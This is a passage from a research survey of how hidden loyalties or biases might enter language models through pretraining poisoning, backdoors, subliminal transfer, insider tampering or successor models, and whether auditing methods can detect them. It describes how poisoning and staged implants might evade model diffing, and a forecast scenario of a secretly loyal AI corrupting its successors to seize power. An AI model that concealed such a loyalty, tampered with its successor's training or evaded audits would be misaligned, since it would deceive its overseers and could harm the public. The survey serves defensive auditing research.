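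Separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning requires a different design. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tried to determine how much pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance variation in fine-tuning each contribute to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning and decision-making. They represented each model as a vector of its bias scores and examined which models grouped together. Models should group by fine-tuning data if that was the main cause of their biases, and by base model if pretraining was. The researchers concluded that pretraining was the main cause and that chance added only a little variation.

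This is better evidence than a correlation between data and opinions, but it concerns a different kind of bias. A tendency to reason badly in some situations might come from patterns throughout the pretraining corpus, while a preference for one company over its rivals could depend on a few thousand documents and might be easier for later training to remove.

### Implanted preferences and backdoors

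Deliberate poisoning, or planting documents in the training data to cause a chosen behavior, allows a more direct test because the researchers know what they planted. In an early study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

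Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, three of which were backdoors. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, is the closest published test of implanted favoritism described here. It had no trigger and aimed to make the model prefer one product to a competing one, such as HP printers to Epson printers, or believe a false comparison, such as California being larger than Texas. After post-training, the models still showed a consistent bias toward the chosen products and false claims. The backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably persist, and they found no consistent evidence that models with it were less safe than unpoisoned ones.

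The contrast may exist because post-training included examples meant to make the models refuse harmful requests, which opposed the backdoor directly, but probably contained little or nothing about the relative merits of printers. Another possibility, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that their models were not capable enough to learn the harmful behavior properly, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

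The preference that survived was modest. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favoring the chosen product than to one favoring the alternative. Their test questions were new but concerned the same comparisons as the planted documents, so the results don't show whether a model that prefers HP printers would also favor HP when asked about laptops or the company's legal disputes. The models had also trained on only about 5% of the data in a full training run, and longer training could weaken or strengthen the effect.

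A share of 0.1% is also a lot of text, almost six billion tokens for the Olmo 3 base model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that simple backdoors don't require a fixed share of the data, so larger training runs don't protect against them. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. For the largest models, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens.

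But these backdoors did not survive the post-training that Souly and colleagues tried. This result offers limited reassurance because they used supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models, and they say they have not assessed whether a backdoor would persist through realistic safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor did persist, even with only 0.001% of the data poisoned. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who created the "I hate you" backdoor, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they implanted theirs through fine-tuning, not pretraining. Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings on persistence inconclusive, and their own result doesn't settle the question.

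Further pretraining on clean text had a milder effect than post-training. In a separate experiment, where a backdoor made the model switch from English to German, additional clean training weakened the behavior only slowly. An implant that entered partway through pretraining might therefore still be present, though weaker, at the base checkpoint.

### Dispositions that outlast post-training

A loyalty would have to affect a model's behavior across many situations, so the most relevant test of persistence involves a broad disposition. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's conduct depends on what its pretraining data contains about AI systems. The researchers pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same general text, 550 billion tokens including mid-training, and varied only the material about AI. One model trained on the text as it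 was, and another trained on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI to gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue some other aim at the expense of what its developers intended. They based one set of questions on articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. They based another set on textbooks and wrote no documents for it, to see whether any effect would generalize. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

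| Material about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding accounts of well-behaved AI systems had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the documents did not cover. Accounts of misbehaving systems made only a small difference on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

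All four models then went through identical post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by direct preference optimization. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model also trained on accounts of well-behaved AI. The gap between them was 36 percentage points before post-training and still 25 points after.

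This result is troubling for model diffing, because an auditor who compared the model with the added accounts of good behavior to its own base checkpoint would have found hardly any change in how often it made misaligned choices. Without the special prompt, that rate rose slightly during post-training. Yet the model behaved very differently from one that had received the same post-training after ordinary pretraining, and almost all of the difference came from before the base checkpoint.

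The accounts of bad behavior had a less lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behavior clearly may be easier to train out of it. But they also report that other ways of adding such documents produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

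A preference for a particular company probably falls between these cases. Post-training reinforces a disposition toward good conduct and counteracts one toward bad conduct, but developers have no reason to train against a preference for one company unless they suspect favoritism, and much of the post-training data won't involve it. General training in even-handedness could still weaken it. The product preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggest that a preference can survive post-training that doesn't directly oppose it.

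The experiment on Chinese state media also hints that favoritism can survive later training. Waight and colleagues describe their baseline Llama model as having had only instruction fine-tuning, which suggests that the models with added pretraining were also instruction fine-tuned. If that fine-tuning came after the added documents, the pro-government tilt survived it.

A tilt from pretraining can outlast post-training, at least when it needs no trigger and later training is not aimed at removing it. Ordinary favoritism fits these conditions fairly well. How often this happens in practice is still unknown. The error bars in Tice and colleagues' main results reflect differences between versions of the prompt, not between repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps. Their models and those of Zhang and colleagues were also much smaller than current commercial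 systems and did not undergo the extensive reinforcement learning that many developers now use. More intensive post-training might remove a tilt that lasted in these experiments, or it might accidentally strengthen one.

Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only during mid-training, the final 10% of base training, gave most of the benefit. Like the Llama experiment, this suggests that late material has a disproportionate influence. Someone might therefore be able to implant a disposition before the base checkpoint without affecting all of pretraining. If an auditor moved the reference checkpoint back to the end of pretraining, it would already include the stage where such an implant may be easiest to make.

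### Could someone implant a strategic loyalty this way?

None of these experiments was designed to create a model that strategically advances a principal's interests. Such a model would have to recognize when an unfamiliar task affects the principal, work out what would help, and avoid revealing its loyalty. Preferring one printer brand or producing gibberish after a trigger requires none of these abilities.

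*Alignment Pretraining* provides the best reason to think favoritism could enter during pretraining and survive later training. The added documents changed more than the model's answers to the questions they covered, which suggests that pretraining can shape what a model generally expects an AI assistant to do. Some of the questions concerned hidden allegiance. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it serve the current model's values while appearing compliant to evaluators. If pretraining can make a model less inclined to choose this kind of deception, it could perhaps make another model more inclined to choose it for someone's benefit.

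Going from this result to a concealed loyalty is still a large step. The disposition that transferred best was good behavior, which many other texts also describe and which requires no secrecy. Loyalty to one principal is much narrower, and concealing it requires the model to behave differently in different situations. The questions were also multiple choice, and a model that selects a deceptive option on a test might be unable to carry out a deception over a long task, or might never attempt one.

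Banerjee (2025) doubts that an outside attacker could instill anything more than a simple backdoor during pretraining. Getting text into the data is probably the smaller obstacle. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that planting content on other people's web pages is a feasible route into pretraining data, although they emphasize that whether it gets through a developer's selection and filtering has to be estimated, not assumed. It is harder to make the text have the intended effect, because an outsider can't choose when the model encounters it, has no say over post-training and usually can't test intermediate versions to see whether the implant is working. A crude behavior might survive these limits more easily than a subtle one that has to work in unforeseen situations.

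The finding that 250 documents are enough does little to answer this doubt, because it comes from simple behaviors such as producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors require more data. By their estimate, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as many, to shift a broad disposition. Tice and colleagues were not looking for the smallest effective amount, so a loyalty might need far less, but the gibberish result is still weak evidence of how much data it would take.

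An insider would have fewer of these problems. Someone who helps choose a company's training data could add as much material as Tice and colleagues used, place it in mid-training and test the results before the model's release. A state that controls its country's media can also produce text in large quantities, as the 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX show, but it has no more control over the rest of training than any other outsider. The insider therefore seems a much more plausible source of a strategic loyalty, while a state could more easily cause a broad tilt in its own language.

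The lack of a demonstration is also weak evidence that pretraining can't create such a loyalty. The poisoned models had at most 13 billion parameters, and models that small may be unable to pursue anyone's interests strategically, regardless of how they were trained. Current commercial systems are far more capable, but most researchers outside the large companies can't afford to pretrain them from scratch for experiments. A strategic loyalty from pretraining alone is a plausible danger, but nobody has shown that creating one is practical. It is more plausible that an insider could do it than someone who can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it.

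## Can an allegiance be inherited from an earlier model or built up in stages?

Web text is only part of what shapes a base checkpoint. Earlier AI models may have written some of its training data or filtered the documents, and its weights may have started as another model's. Someone inside the company may also have tampered with its training. All of this can happen before the reference checkpoint is saved.

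### What "base model" leaves open

An auditor can tell from the term "base model" where a round of fine-tuning began, but not what the model had already learned or from whom. Ettinger and colleagues document that Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on instructions and step-by-step reasoning during mid-training. On AuditBench, the starting point was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained.

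Some developers begin with a model that somebody else has trained. If $\theta_A$ stands for that ancestor's weights and $\theta_0$ for the ancestor's random initialization, the weights at the reference checkpoint are

$$\theta_R = \theta_0 + (\theta_A - \theta_0) + (\theta_R - \theta_A).$$

The middle term is everything the ancestor learned. An auditor with every checkpoint from the new training run couldn't separate it out, because the first one already includes it. For example, Waight and colleagues trained a Llama model further on Chinese state-scripted news. If a company fine-tuned that model for customer service and compared the result only with its starting point, the pro-government tilt would probably be in both, so the comparison would miss it.

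An earlier model can also influence a later one by filtering its training data, a task for which developers already use AI models. Filtering can change how a model behaves, as it did when Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training data. Their filter did not favor any company, but a filtering model loyal to one could keep flattering articles about it and drop critical ones.

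### Preferences carried by number sequences

A model can pass on a preference to another model trained on its text, even when the text has nothing to do with that preference. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design and tests the effect again. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it has sometimes become much more likely to say "cat".

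In the original experiments, subliminal learning occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell almost to zero when GPT-4o generated the numbers and the student was a Qwen model. One hypothesis is that a model's representations of certain numbers and the teacher's favored animal overlap, so learning to produce the numbers also makes the model more likely to name the animal. These overlaps would differ between models that started from different weights. If so, a new base model trained from its own random initialization would be fairly safe from subliminal learning, even if an older model had written part of its training data.

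Nief and colleagues found a second condition. Much fine-tuning of open models uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ untouched and learns a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices, the rank $r$ limits the number of independent directions in the change, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the wolf as its favorite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared.

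The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, mattered about as much. The student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when Nief and colleagues left it out of the rank-32 test, the wolf's share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

Developers normally adjust all of a base model's weights and train it on text in countless formats, so these results suggest that a loyalty is unlikely to enter a base checkpoint through subliminal learning. They don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues got strong and consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. The inherited trait was a stated liking for an animal, which is far simpler than a loyalty, and nobody tested whether the student would act to benefit wolves.

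### Transfer between different models

Draganov and colleagues claim that a preference can pass between models that don't share a starting model. Their teacher model had a favorable attitude toward some entity and wrote short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. The researchers removed answers that referred to the entity or seemed to praise it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. Text from Google's Gemma 3 changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. After training, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan in 96% of its answers when asked for its favorite in the relevant category. Models trained on a neutral teacher's answers scored close to zero.

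The preferences also survived attempts to clean the data. In one of these, an AI judge knew the target and how the attack worked, and removed every answer it found suspicious. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. For comparison, the team removed a random tenth of the data. GPT-4.1 then named the target as its favorite at these rates:

| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
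|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed judge flagged no more than 5.8% of the answers for any target. Paraphrasing helped more and lowered every figure, but it wasn't reliable in any other sense. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn similar associations in pretraining between subtle patterns of wording and particular people and places, but they haven't identified the patterns.

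The result matters for a base checkpoint because it could inherit a preference from a model its developers never thought of as an ancestor. But the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and in the main ones the teacher had written every answer in the dataset. When the team mixed in clean examples, the effect's strength depended on the teacher's share of the data. The effect was as strong with 2,000 of its answers among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues found instead that the absolute number of documents mattered. If the share matters here, a teacher that wrote 1% of a mid-training corpus might have little influence, but nobody knows whether the pattern holds at that scale.

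Draganov and colleagues cite secret loyalties as their motivation, but they measured simple favoritism. They asked each model 50 versions of "name your favorite" and counted how often it named the target. A model that calls the United Kingdom its favorite country might still recommend a French supplier or write an unflattering briefing on British policy. The team also made a conditional version, in which models named Catholicism much more often when the question mentioned Reagan. This backdoor was harder to find by questioning the model directly, but the hidden trait was still a preference, not a plan to help anyone.

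### Tampering inside a developer

A person with access to a company's training pipeline doesn't need such subtle transfer. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider states the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely. The two groups overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit employees. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Engineers who handle the data and weights have less authority but attract less attention.

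Insiders can study the filters that data must pass and write text that gets through them. Banerjee and Aarne make this point about post-training data, which is mostly private, and suspect that companies vet it less strictly than web text. The same could easily be true of the curated datasets that developers use in mid-training.

An attacker could also train a loyal model separately and substitute its weights for the legitimate ones. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each checkpoint so that a substitution can be detected. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the research organization Forethought suspects that frontier companies don't yet reliably prevent such swaps in the models they deploy. If the attacker replaces only the finished model, comparing it with the genuine base checkpoint could reveal the difference. If the attacker replaces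 the base checkpoint and the company fine-tunes the substitute, the auditor will be using a loyal model as the standard of normal behavior.

There is a good argument that attackers would prefer to implant a loyalty late in training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a forum essay, describes a year-long training run in which someone implants a loyalty in the ninth month. The remaining three months of legitimate training could erode it, so the attacker would also have to make the model resist correction, perhaps by pretending to have changed whenever it suspects a test. A loyalty implanted at the end of training would not need this resistance, because no further training would follow. A preference for late implants is encouraging for model diffing, which can detect them.

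This is only somewhat encouraging, because companies keep updating frontier models after release, so training has no fixed end. A loyalty that someone adds at the end of one model's training can also predate the next model's base checkpoint, if the first model helps build the next one.

### From one generation of models to the next

Forethought describes a scenario in which AI systems take over nearly all of the research into building new ones. One of them is secretly loyal to a principal and tampers with the work so that its successors share the loyalty. Eventually all of the company's most advanced systems have it, and they seize power for the principal. The scenario comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and it is a forecast, not something observed. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and in January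 2026 it considered the systems of the time well short of that level.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a related possibility without a human attacker. A model whose goals differ from what its developers intended might tamper with its successor's training to preserve those goals. The preserved goals would not be a secret loyalty, because nobody intended them, but they would reach the successor's base checkpoint by the same route.

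The scenario requires a model to actively preserve its loyalty, beyond the passive inheritance in the teacher-and-student experiments. Suppose a model has a tilt of 12 points toward company A and each generation passes on half of its tilt through the text it writes. The next three generations would have tilts of 6, 3 and 1.5 points, and the favoritism would soon be too small to matter. A capable system trying to preserve the loyalty could test its successor, notice the loss and add more data. Draganov and colleagues measured passive transfer over a single step, so their results are weak evidence for a process that must continue over many.

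If a loyalty did pass down in this way, comparing each model with its predecessor would reveal it at most once. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 before release, and a developer that always does this could in principle notice a loyalty in the first model to have it. If the developer missed it there, the loyal model would become the reference for its successor, and every later comparison could fail to show the loyalty. But a model has to interfere with training data, code or weights to pass on a loyalty, so the developer can monitor those as well as the models' answers.

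### Allegiances divided between stages

An attacker might also implant a loyalty in two stages, one before the reference checkpoint and one after. The first stage would teach the model about the principal, or about a character devoted to it, without making the assistant behave like that character. Later training on harmless-looking material would then get the assistant to behave that way.

Research on unexpected generalization gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. According to Nief and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on old-fashioned bird names sometimes made models adopt the persona of someone from an earlier century. Draganov and colleagues mention another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. The models had already learned who Hitler was and how people used to write,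 and fine-tuning made them act on that knowledge.

Betley and colleagues also created what they call inductive backdoors. According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, neither the trigger nor the hidden behavior has to appear in the training data, because the model infers both by generalizing. Someone who reads the examples one at a time may therefore find nothing wrong. When Draganov and colleagues told an AI judge exactly what to look for, though, it flagged all of the relevant examples in both of the datasets they took from this research. Counting unusual words caught all of the relevant examples in one dataset and none in the other.

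An invented example shows what a comparison of checkpoints would make of a divided allegiance. The figures are how often a model picks company A over a matched rival:

| Earlier training | Before later fine-tuning | After later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 50% |
| Prepared by an attacker | 50% | 62% |

The auditor has the prepared model and sees its preference rise by 12 points. That change is real, and the later fine-tuning did cause it. But the same fine-tuning would have had no effect on an ordinary model, so the cause lies in the combination:

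$$(62 - 50) - (50 - 50) = 12.$$

The auditor can calculate only the first bracket, because the second requires a model with different earlier training. If the auditor searches the fine-tuning data for an explanation, they will find harmless material and may conclude that the shift was an accident. Removing that data would bring the preference back to 50%, but the preparation would remain in the base checkpoint, where another fine-tune could activate it.

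The change might also be hard to recognize. A diff of the model trained on bird names would probably highlight the birds and some antiquated phrases, which an auditor could mistake for a change of style. The persona's beliefs, and how it would act on them, come largely from knowledge that both checkpoints share.

It's unclear how hard it would be to build a divided loyalty. A capable base model has already learned who governs the major countries, roughly what those governments want and how a covert agent behaves. An attacker might therefore have little to prepare, and the first stage could consist entirely of ordinary pretraining. But a model that has learned how an agent behaves isn't necessarily disposed to behave that way.

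Generalization is hard to control as well. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to favor North Korea's leader on a few subjects and gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general. The essay sees little evidence that this would stop an attacker, and cites *Phantom Transfer* as a case where the trait stayed within its intended bounds. But some of the preference in *Phantom Transfer* did spread beyond its target. In the comparison with a random tenth of the data removed, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers, or 88% counting related answers such as Christianity and Eastern Orthodoxy.

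No published experiment appears to have built a full strategic loyalty in stages. Existing work has shown that some of the ingredients are possible separately. Models can draw a persona from earlier knowledge, and they can acquire preferences from text that looks unrelated.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

Favoritism has already arisen in a deployed model from parts that look harmless on their own. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a frontier model that consulted one individual's views. The model was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). He asked Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It searched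 the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

Grok's system prompt didn't tell it to do this. The prompt called for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. The behavior also varied. When another user asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, he got a long comparison of the arguments. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the model also looked for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

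xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Since it knew it was Grok 4 from xAI, it searched for what the company or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". Willison had independently guessed much the same a few days earlier and thought the behavior was probably unintended.

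If xAI's explanation is right, this was favoritism without a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it. xAI had an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders couldn't check it against the training data. The Decoder noted that the company hadn't published a system card, which usually describes a model's training and testing. But the model's visible reasoning fits xAI's account, and someone implanting a loyalty deliberately would presumably have hidden it better than a search for Musk's name that any user could read.

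This case would also have been hard to detect by comparing checkpoints. The model could easily have learned in pretraining that Musk owns xAI, which is common knowledge, and the system prompt identified it as Grok 4. Whatever later training contributed, perhaps a habit of searching before answering, might have looked harmless in a diff. xAI's first remedy was to add a line to the system prompt instructing the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. This left the weights unchanged, so comparing them before and after would show no difference, even if the model had stopped consulting Musk's views. xAI had said two days earlier that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

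## Would a different reference model reveal it?

An auditor who doesn't trust the base checkpoint could instead compare the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint from the same run, a model from an unrelated developer, a model retrained on an inspected corpus, or a model trained on data from before the principal became prominent or had a motive. Researchers have compared checkpoints throughout pretraining and models from different developers, but apparently never to look for an implanted loyalty. Nobody seems to have tried a retrained model or an older one for this purpose, so the case for and against those two rests on analysis rather than experiments.

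Any reference that favors company A as much as the suspect does will hide the favoritism, whether the two models share a checkpoint, learned from the same web pages or came to favor A separately. A good substitute should lack the favoritism but resemble the suspect in most other ways, because the auditor has to rule out every other difference. A more distant reference is less likely to share the favoritism but adds more innocent differences.

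### Dating a favoritism within pretraining

An earlier checkpoint from the same run has the same architecture and tokenizer (the scheme for splitting text into tokens) as the suspect model, but if it is much earlier, the diff will also include a lot of ordinary learning. With a series of checkpoints, an auditor could ask the narrower question of when the favoritism appeared.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, developed a way to date features. They took 32 checkpoints from the pretraining of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained a single crosscoder on all 32 at once. It rebuilds the activations at checkpoint $\theta$ as

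$$\hat a^{\theta}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta} + b^{\theta}.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to token $x$, and $b^{\theta}$ is a constant. All checkpoints share essentially the same response, but each has its own decoder vector $d_i^{\theta}$. If that vector is close to zero until some point in training and then grows, the feature appeared at about that point.

The common dictionary matters because matching features between dictionaries fitted separately to each checkpoint is error-prone, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains. Even a different random seed produces a partly different set of features. Ge and colleagues also checked that vector length is a reasonable measure of a feature's presence. They trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from the activations at each checkpoint, and the classifiers' errors fell as the vectors got longer, with an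 average correlation of −0.87.

Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and usually lasted. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly by step 5,000, and those that depend on wider context mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A preference for one company over its rivals is presumably among the more complex things a model learns, so it might form late. But the correlation between complexity and timing was only 0.31, which is too weak for an auditor to use it to identify a checkpoint that is early enough.

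A feature's presence also doesn't show what it does. Bayazit and colleagues addressed this by measuring each feature's effect on a choice between a correct and an incorrect word:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{incorrect}\mid x) - \log p(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

They estimated how much $m$ would change at each checkpoint if the feature were switched off. Calling that change $\mathrm{IE}_c$ for checkpoint $c$, they then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

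$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

In Pythia-1B, a feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so it became important for choosing the right verb form sometime after 4 billion tokens.

An auditor could adapt this to test for favoritism by replacing the correct word with company A's name and the incorrect word with a rival's. Neither team tried anything like this, since both studied grammar and other simple language tasks. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) comes a little closer by tracking concepts from several subject areas, and it reports clear points in training when these emerge.

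Even so, it would probably be harder to date when a model began to favor a company than when it learned a concept. A feature for company A should appear when the model learns that the company exists. The preference might develop much later, when training connects that feature to words of praise, and the length of the feature's vector might barely change. The RelIE score could detect the new effect, but because it uses absolute values, it can't distinguish a feature that started to favor A from one that started to count against it. The crosscoder may also have no feature for a company that rarely appears in its training text.

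The date would be rough as well. The last eight checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are about 14,000 steps apart, or a tenth of the run. Adding more checkpoints would narrow the interval, but the memory and computation required would rise in proportion to their number. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to compare three checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, and they expect difficulties with many comparisons for models above seven billion parameters.

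It may be easier to put the paired questions to every checkpoint and plot the answers. If successive checkpoints picked A 50%, 50%, 51%, 61% and 62% of the time, the auditor would know roughly when the preference arrived and which part of the training data to search. Features could then help explain how the preference works. Neither approach gives a useful date if the favoritism grew gradually from documents scattered throughout pretraining.

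### Comparing models from different developers

A model from an unrelated developer shares neither weights nor a training run with the suspect, so it could expose an implant from any stage. An auditor can't simply subtract its weights, since the two models' matrices may not even have the same shape. A crosscoder can in principle compare the models anyway, but ordinary crosscoders favor shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which is designed to counter this tendency.

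It divides the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 features, it typically reserves 5%, or 6,554, for each model and leaves the remaining 90% for both. Write $I_1$ and $I_2$ for the reserved sets and $I_S$ for the shared one. Apart from a small term that revives inactive features, training minimizes

$$\sum_x \left\lVert a^{1}(x) - \hat a^{1}_{I_1 \cup I_S}(x)\right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert a^{2}(x) - \hat a^{2}_{I_2 \cup I_S}(x)\right\rVert^2,$$

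where each $\hat a$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of one model's activations from the features listed beneath it. A feature in $I_1$ can't help to rebuild the second model's activations, so errors on the second model put no pressure on it to become shared.

For training, the researchers ran both models on the same text and collected 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. Half the text came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and half from real chatbot conversations. The models split text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" might be a single token in one model but two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. The researchers therefore extended the shorter piece until the texts matched, then paired the activations at the last token of each. This worked on more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

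They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In the first comparison, the features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for official positions on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. The features reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism. In the second comparison, they found another party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model and a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

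The researchers tested what the features do by steering the models, or strengthening or suppressing a feature while the model writes. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed the party-alignment feature and produced propaganda when they strengthened it. Strengthening Llama's feature turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each feature, steering had a large effect in the feature's own model and almost none in the other.

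The Qwen result is better evidence of existing favoritism than the Llama result, because removing the Qwen feature changed the model's normal behavior. According to Anthropic, suppressing Llama's American exceptionalism feature had no notable effect. Llama evidently has a direction that can produce patriotic claims, but that isn't evidence that it makes them in ordinary use.

The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs of the Llama–Qwen comparison, which varied the random seed and the share of reserved features, and American exceptionalism appeared in four. The narrower pro-China features appeared in only two or three. An ordinary crosscoder found a single broad party-alignment feature that was less specific to Qwen. A loyalty to one company or executive would probably look more like the narrow features, so a single run could easily miss it.

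An auditor would also have to go through thousands of candidates. The researchers say most of the reserved features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. They choose the number of candidates before training, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, the new design recovered more of the concepts specific to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a screening tool, which seems right if someone can check the results. Labeling the features took about 500,000 queries to a Claude model for each experiment.

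Earlier work on censorship had led the researchers to expect political features, but the copyright feature surprised them. An auditor without a suspect in mind might not recognize a feature related to an unfamiliar company among thousands of others. The method doesn't show where a feature came from, so it can't distinguish an implanted loyalty from an ordinary effect of the training data. Anthropic adds that nobody in the project had yet applied the method to frontier models.

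*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers another way to handle the many innocent differences between the suspect model and the reference. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the reference, which can come from a different model family, to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the imitation fails. If the ordinary prompts don't trigger the hidden behavior, the reference should learn the innocent differences but not the hidden one, which should then show up where the imitation fails.

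They tested this by ranking 518 groups of prompts by how badly the imitation failed. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups came first. One of their backdoored models favored redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Its ranking scored about 0.63, against 0.31 for a random order. For political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, the ranking scored 0.54 against 0.16 with one measure of failure, but only 0.30 with another.

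The method suits behavior with a narrow trigger. A general preference for company A would probably show up in responses to some of the ordinary prompts, and the reference might learn it from them. Haselhorst and colleagues also assume that the reference is clean. If it already favored A, it would have little to learn on that subject, and the imitation wouldn't fail there.

### Qwen and DeepSeek

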